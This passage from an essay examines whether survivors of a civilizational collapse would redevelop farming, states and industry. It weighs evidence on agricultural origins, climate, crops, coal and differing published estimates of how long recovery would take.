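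The replies have different consequences for recovery. If people 120,000 years ago lacked some ability that everyone has today, their failure to start farming is weak evidence about the survivors of a modern collapse. If the climate was too unsteady, farming needs a steady climate, which is rarer than a warm one. If neither was the case, luck may have mattered more than Richerson and colleagues allow.

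### Regions that never began, and people who turned back

Foragers in Australia and most of California had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. California is especially hard to explain if farming was bound to begin, because its climate resembles that of the Near East and maize was growing in the neighboring Southwest by about 4,000 years ago. Southwestern farmers irrigated their fields, and their methods would have worked in California with modest changes.

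Richerson and colleagues reply that Californians were moving in the same direction, but more slowly. They began grinding small seeds in quantity after about 4,500 years ago, came to rely on acorns after about 2,800 years ago, and added more small seeds after about 1,200 years ago. By 11,000 years ago, the Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages, made large amounts of pottery and ate many plants. Yet the first clearly domesticated plants there date from after 3,000 years ago, and intensive farming arrived with rice from the mainland about 500 years later.

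These cases are evidence of a general tendency to get more food from plants, but they don't show that it always ends in farming. If 11,000 years isn't long enough to count against a claim about "the long run", it is hard to say how long would be. But regions such as Europe shouldn't count as failures, because farming arrived there from West Asia, and after that nobody there could invent it independently.

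Some people also gave up farming. It spread into the southern and eastern Great Basin of the western United States about 1,000 years ago, but hunting and gathering later replaced it. A similar reversal took place in southern Sweden between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in much of Neolithic Britain largely abandoned cereals some centuries after adopting them, and ate wild foods such as hazelnuts instead. They kept their livestock, so they did not give up farming altogether.

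The Polynesians who settled Hawaii and New Zealand are the most telling case. They came from farming societies, but on these uninhabited islands they lived largely by foraging for a few centuries, until their numbers had grown. Lenton and Scheffer explain that where there are few people, foraging often yields more food for the same work, so a community can take up some farming and drop it again. Once the population is larger than wild food could support, giving up farming would mean famine. Richerson and colleagues consider reversals rare, but most of their examples of lasting farming come from populations that were already too large to live on wild food.

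The ratchet also worked slowly at first. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, a later restatement of the climate argument, cites evidence that early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent grew about as fast as forager populations in western North America. The farmers' advantage is hard to detect before the mid-Holocene. Since domesticating a cereal also took thousands of years, the climate had to stay suitable for many generations.

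### What can the number of origins prove?

The Holocene makes up 11,700 of the last 300,000 years, or 3.9 percent. If farming began eleven times, as Larson and colleagues' count suggests, and each origin fell at random within those 300,000 years, the chance that all eleven would fall in the Holocene is 0.039¹¹, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. A shared trigger therefore explains the timing far better than coincidence does.

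That tiny number exaggerates the case because nobody could have started farming in Mexico before people reached the Americas. A fairer test uses only West Asia, China and New Guinea, and only the last 50,000 years or so, when modern humans were living in all three. The chance that all three origins would fall in the Holocene is then (11,700/50,000)³, or about 1 in 80, which makes a coincidence unlikely but not absurd. The calculation also doesn't identify the trigger, which could have been a steadier climate, more carbon dioxide, stronger seasons or several of these together.

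If the origins did share a trigger, they aren't eleven separate trials of whether farming was bound to begin. They are still good evidence that people in a climate like the Holocene's will start to farm somewhere. Many of them came thousands of years after the ice age ended, in regions with no known contact, so they are close to being separate trials of that narrower question. But because they share that climate, they amount to only one trial of whether such a climate will arise or last.

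The first origin also deserves less weight than the rest. Anyone who writes about the history of farming almost certainly lives in a society that farms. They would find at least one origin in the past even if farming had been a fluke.

We can correct for this in the example of ten isolated regions, each with a 1 percent chance of developing farming. At least one region would develop it in about 10 percent of possible histories, and only in those would anyone be around to ask the question. A second region would also develop it in about 4 percent of those histories. If each region's chance were 50 percent instead, that figure would be about 99 percent, with or without the correction. A second origin is therefore strong evidence that farming wasn't a fluke, even though the first is almost no evidence. With a 1 percent chance per region, the correction raises the probability of four or more origins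 from about 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 48,000, which is still very small.

The same correction matters much more for what we can conclude about the trigger. Suppose farming is possible only in a long, calm, warm period, and that each of the ten regions then has a 50 percent chance of developing it. People who live in a farming world then have an 83 percent chance of finding four or more origins in their past. That holds whether such a period was certain to come or had only a 10 percent chance of coming, because in the other 90 percent of histories nobody would be there to count the origins. So we can't tell from the number of origins how lucky we were to get the Holocene. For that we need climate records from earlier warm periods, and the evidence for the most recent of those conflicts.

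## Would survivors of a collapse rebuild farming and industry?

The first farmers had to start with wild plants and had nobody to copy. Survivors of a modern collapse would have domesticated crops, metal tools and books about how to use them, but also a hotter climate and less easily accessible coal. Most of their advantages would fade within decades or centuries, while the warming would last for thousands of years and the coal would not come back. Their prospects would therefore depend heavily on how soon they began to rebuild.

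### Crops, tools and knowledge

Maize shows how large survivors' head start over the first farmers could be. An ear of its wild ancestor, teosinte, has about a dozen kernels at most, each in a hard case, while a modern ear has several hundred bare ones. MacAskill makes this comparison and a similar one for watermelon in *What We Owe the Future*, citing in his notes a 1990 study of maize by John Doebley and colleagues and a 2021 study of the watermelon's origins by Susanne Renner and colleagues. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, agree that even heirloom varieties would yield far more than anything the first farmers had. They add that some recent varieties, such as those bred to withstand a particular weedkiller, may do badly without the rest of modern agriculture.

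Much of today's maize grows from hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing two inbred lines. Seed saved from a hybrid crop will germinate but doesn't breed true. Where the two lines carry different versions of a gene, every hybrid plant has one of each, but only half of the next generation does when the hybrids pollinate one another. Much of a hybrid's vigor comes from these mixed pairs, so a farmer who replants can expect to lose roughly half of what the crossing gained, and the plants will be less uniform. In a large field, later replantings lose little more, because the share of mixed pairs stays at about half. The resulting maize is poorer than the hybrid but still very different from teosinte, its wild ancestor. Most wheat, barley, beans and lentils fertilize themselves and breed nearly true, and potatoes and cassava grow from pieces of the parent plant.

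Saved seed is useful only if people keep sowing it. The economist John Gowdy asserts in *Our hunter-gatherer future* (2020) that today's rice, wheat and maize would disappear without human help. He is probably right about maize, because its kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, and when a cob falls, the seedlings come up in a clump and crowd each other out. Wheat can sprout in an abandoned field for a few years before weeds take over. Rice is a counterexample, because in many places the weedy rice that infests paddies descends from cultivated rice that regained the ability to shed its seed. Bananas, taro and cassava can persist in old tropical gardens, and fruit trees can live for decades.

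If people everywhere gave up farming for several generations, their descendants might find no maize and little wheat. But the world has hundreds of millions of small farms, and it is hard to see why planting would stop on all of them. Even if it did, wild barley and wild einkorn still grow in West Asia, so people there could start with the same wild plants as the first farmers.

Knowledge would fade too. Rodriguez counted about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. But people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Builders largely forgot how to make Roman concrete while the Pantheon was still standing.

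MacAskill's notes describe a worse case, the "Tasmania effect". Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people then gradually made fewer bone tools, stopped making them about 3,500 years ago, and gave up eating fish. The usual explanation is that most learners do slightly worse than their teachers, and a small population has too few exceptional learners to make up for it. Archaeologists dispute whether isolation caused these losses. If it did, small, scattered groups of survivors could lose skills that books don't teach well, such as forging a plowshare.

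### Is 80 million people enough?

MacAskill's comparison between the 80 million survivors of a 99 percent catastrophe and the world of 2500 BC rests on a simple calculation. He starts from an estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and assumes steady growth of 0.04 percent a year:

4 million × e^(0.0004 × 7,500) ≈ 80 million in 2500 BC

Population didn't grow this evenly, so the date is approximate. By then Egypt had pyramids and Mesopotamia had had cities for more than a thousand years. A world of 80 million people can evidently support states, writing and long-distance trade.

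One objection is that falling to a low population differs from starting with one. MacAskill credits this point to the researcher Matthew van der Merwe and illustrates it by saying that he was perfectly healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but would die if he shrank to that weight now.

Van der Merwe's objection is serious. In 2500 BC most households grew their own food, and those that didn't lived near people who did. Many survivors of a modern catastrophe would never have grown anything, and would have relied on fuel, medicines and spare parts from supply chains that no longer existed. Where survivors lived would also matter more than how many there were, since a few thousand people on each of many islands can't trade or specialize as a single large population can. Baum and colleagues think that if civilization failed, the survivors might be mainly subsistence farmers, foragers and others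 who already supply their own needs. That would weaken the objection, because they depend much less on the system that had collapsed.

In an interview in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez describes a harsher scenario, in which a war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99 percent of humanity. That would leave 800,000 people, a fifth of MacAskill's figure for 10,000 BC. Baum and colleagues report estimates of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population that could last for many generations, so 800,000 would be plenty if enough of them lived close together.

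Survivors might have little need to depend on farming, however, because a population crash would leave plenty of wild food for each of them. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand brought crops and planted gardens from early on, but they still got much of their food from seals, fish and large flightless birds while these were plentiful. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 800,000 people would take about 160 years to reach 4 million and 460 years to reach 80 million. If they stopped sowing maize in the meantime, it would die out long before they needed it.

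### Would the climate allow farming?

Gowdy thinks farming would not return. He thinks continued burning of fossil fuels could warm the world by eight degrees or more and bring back the unstable climate of the Pleistocene. He argues that if Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger are right that such a climate once made farming impossible, it would do so again. He also argues that the main grain crops would have died out and that foragers never chose farming in the first place.

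The last reason is weak, because the competitive ratchet that Richerson and colleagues describe works whether or not anybody prefers farming. Gowdy's central claim also combines two different things, heat and instability. The sharpest climate swings recorded in the Greenland ice cores happened in a glacial world with huge northern ice sheets, and a much hotter world would not necessarily behave the same way. His projection of the future climate, which he calls a rough guess, reuses the late Pleistocene pattern. He has better evidence that heat damages harvests. In the hot summer of 2003, maize production fell by 30 percent in France and 36 percent in Italy.

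MacAskill interprets the evidence on extreme warming much more optimistically. His notes cite a 2014 finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that five degrees of local warming has almost no effect on yields in temperate regions. The major crops die at 40 to 50 degrees Celsius. He estimates that even 15 degrees of warming would push only parts of the tropics past those limits, and only for part of the year, while North America, Europe and China would stay below them.

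Newer research makes the temperate zone look less safe. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions, accounting for how farmers adapt. They estimated that each degree of global warming cuts food production by about 120 calories per person per day. Most of the estimated losses were in today's breadbaskets, partly because farmers there have had little need to adapt to heat.

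A fall in crop yields that would be disastrous for eight billion people need not stop 80 million survivors from farming. If each hectare yielded an eighth of what it does now, they could feed themselves from about 8 percent of today's farmland. They would need reasonably dependable harvests in some regions, but not a good average yield worldwide. Repeated crop failures are therefore a bigger threat to them than lower yields, and forecasts of such failures are much less certain than forecasts of average yields.

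The warming would last longer than anything the survivors had saved. MacAskill's best guess is that temperatures would stay roughly level for 10,000 years after emissions stopped, because melting ice sheets would offset the slow fall in greenhouse gases. Baum and colleagues suggest that the chance of farming returning might be high soon after the collapse, fall while the world is hot, and rise again as the climate cools toward early Holocene conditions. After that, it might rise and fall with the ice ages. They estimate very roughly that one in three warm periods is suitable for starting agriculture, because our species has lived through about three and farmed in one.

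Nuclear winter would be more sudden but much shorter. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the world for perhaps five to ten years. MacAskill notes that the models are controversial and that some predict far less cooling. He also points out that Australia produces about six times as many food calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Many more than 80 million people would still be alive. The danger to farming would be that hungry people ate their seed and breeding animals before sunlight returned.

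### From farms to states

Archaeologists usually list about six places where primary states formed: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus Valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. Some doubt that the Indus cities belonged to a state. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) cites a study by Borcan and colleagues that found farming came before the state in nearly every case. It also cites Wand and Hoyer, who traced the growth of complex societies in 23 regions and found that it typically took about 2,500 years. States formed independently in several regions, which suggests that state formation, like farming, doesn't depend on a rare accident.

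New Guinea, where people were gardening at Kuk Swamp nearly 7,000 years ago, never developed a state of its own. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) explains this by arguing that states depended on food that was easy to seize, and that a large surplus wasn't enough. Farmers harvest cereals all at once and have to store them for months, so a tax collector or raider knows when to come and what to take. Many root crops can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat them, and they are bulky and soon rot once dug up, so rulers can't easily live off them.

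To test this, the three economists compared preindustrial societies across the world. Societies were more hierarchical where the land favored cereals over roots and tubers. More productive land had no such effect once they accounted for that difference. Their theory fits New Guinea, whose farmers grew taro, yams and bananas, but steep mountains and many small, separate communities may also have kept rulers from gaining control there.

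Survivors' choice of crop could therefore have lasting effects. Potatoes and cassava might keep more people alive at first but give a new government less to tax. Preservation can reduce this disadvantage. People in the Andes, for example, freeze-dried potatoes to make them last for years. Baum and colleagues find it reassuring that grain now grows in all major regions of the world.

### From states to industry

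Unlike farming, industry did not arise independently in several places. Baum and colleagues note that the Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans had learning and large trading networks but never industrialized. Economic historians disagree about why industry began in Britain. Robert Allen emphasizes high wages and cheap energy, which made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines, while Joel Mokyr emphasizes the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution. If industry needed all of these conditions at once, survivors might wait a very long time for them to recur.

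MacAskill acknowledges that the Americas were not close to industrializing by AD 1500, despite thousands of years of farming. He suggests that these societies may have settled into a stable pattern that did not lead toward industry, or that industrialization may be very hard.

His reply that survivors would still know about industrial processes is a good one if recovery begins within a few generations, because survivors who kept farming could copy their books and study old machines. The argument is poor if recovery starts from foraging. Jehn estimates that moving from foraging to an advanced preindustrial society takes about 4,500 years even in good conditions, far longer than an uncopied paper book would last. Steel and concrete would also deteriorate in that time. MacAskill notes that modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after about 20 years, and Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking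 as an existential risk*, estimates that much of the metal ever refined would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years.

Coal is the other difficulty, because the industrial revolution ran on it and miners have already taken much of what was easiest to reach. MacAskill's notes suggest that plenty remains for now. The world used about 44 exajoules of energy between 1800 and 1850, and a single Wyoming mine, North Antelope Rochelle, still holds about 24 exajoules in coal. Surface coal reserves worldwide came to about 7,800 exajoules in 2010, slightly more than all the fossil fuel energy people used between 1800 and 1980.

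These figures probably overstate what survivors could use. A seam counts as surface coal if a modern company can reach it with explosives and giant excavators, even if people with shovels could not. Much of it also lies far from where survivors would live. But they would have alternatives to coal. Charcoal can replace it in smelting wherever enough trees grow, and Baum and colleagues consider wind and water power fairly easy to tap. MacAskill mentions that Argentina and Brazil at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. Unlike survivors, however, those countries could buy machinery from others that had already industrialized with coal.

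Baum and colleagues tentatively expect each successive civilization to be smaller than the last, mainly because of depleted fossil fuels. MacAskill shares some of this worry and gives lower odds of recovery if the accessible fossil fuels are gone.

### What different authors mean by recovery

Arepo complains that writers on this subject rarely define recovery. The estimates measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement among them.

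Rodriguez's best guess is that survivors would take between 100 and 3,700 years to regain current levels of technology, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She first estimated how long industry would take to follow farming if history ran again, then assumed that surviving goods, knowledge and institutions would speed this up by a factor of 3 to 90. Because that factor is so uncertain, we can't learn much from it about when recovery would happen. Her high odds of eventual recovery depend less on the factor, because even 33,000 years is short compared with how long she expects humanity to survive natural disasters. In a separate post, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she considers whether the survivors would die out within decades, not whether they would rebuild.

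Jehn also measures recovery by the return of modern developed societies. He estimates that foragers would take about 5,000 years to reach that point, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, but only if conditions are favorable. His evidence for the first stage, from foraging to farming, includes how quickly ancient populations grew back after declines. This evidence is indirect, since a population can recover without changing the way it gets food. He thinks a return to preindustrial life is likely if the environment isn't too badly damaged, but he is unsure whether industry would return.

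Baum and colleagues give the most useful assessment here because they judge the recovery of farming and of industry separately. They think farming would very probably return if people lost it, but that industry would be about as likely to stay lost as to return. They give no figures and present their curves as hand-drawn sketches, but they are clearly far less optimistic than MacAskill, whose estimate is 95 percent.

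Haydn Belfield's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* is called "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so by that standard a recovery has to restore humanity's long-term prospects as well as its industry. The optimists' views shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization. MacAskill, who advised her on the project, cites both men in his own chapter.

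Arepo defines recovery as regaining the technology with which a civilization could destroy itself, and argues that the rebuilt society would then have to survive that technology. If the dangerous period lasted 120 years and carried a 0.1 percent risk of collapse each year, a society would have an 89 percent chance of surviving it (0.999¹²⁰). If scarcer resources made progress four times slower, the period would last 480 years and the chance would fall to 62 percent. The fourfold slowdown is only an illustration, but a slow recovery could be worse than one that is only late because it would lengthen the dangerous period.

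In his notes, MacAskill adds that a second collapse would be more likely than the first seemed, because the first would be evidence that civilizations like ours are fragile. For example, someone might be 90 percent confident that such a civilization has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a century, but think there is a 10 percent probability that the real chance is 40 percent. Their overall estimate of the risk would be about 5 percent. If civilization did collapse, the probability that the 40 percent figure was correct would rise to about 82 percent, and the expected chance of another collapse after recovery would be about 33 percent.

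Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, is more concerned with how ordinary people fare. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that many early states relied on domination, and that their subjects were often healthier and freer after the states fell. By that measure, the return of a state isn't necessarily a recovery. He doesn't expect people to fare as well after a modern collapse, because people in the past could leave a failing state and go back to farming or foraging, and most people today don't know how to do either.
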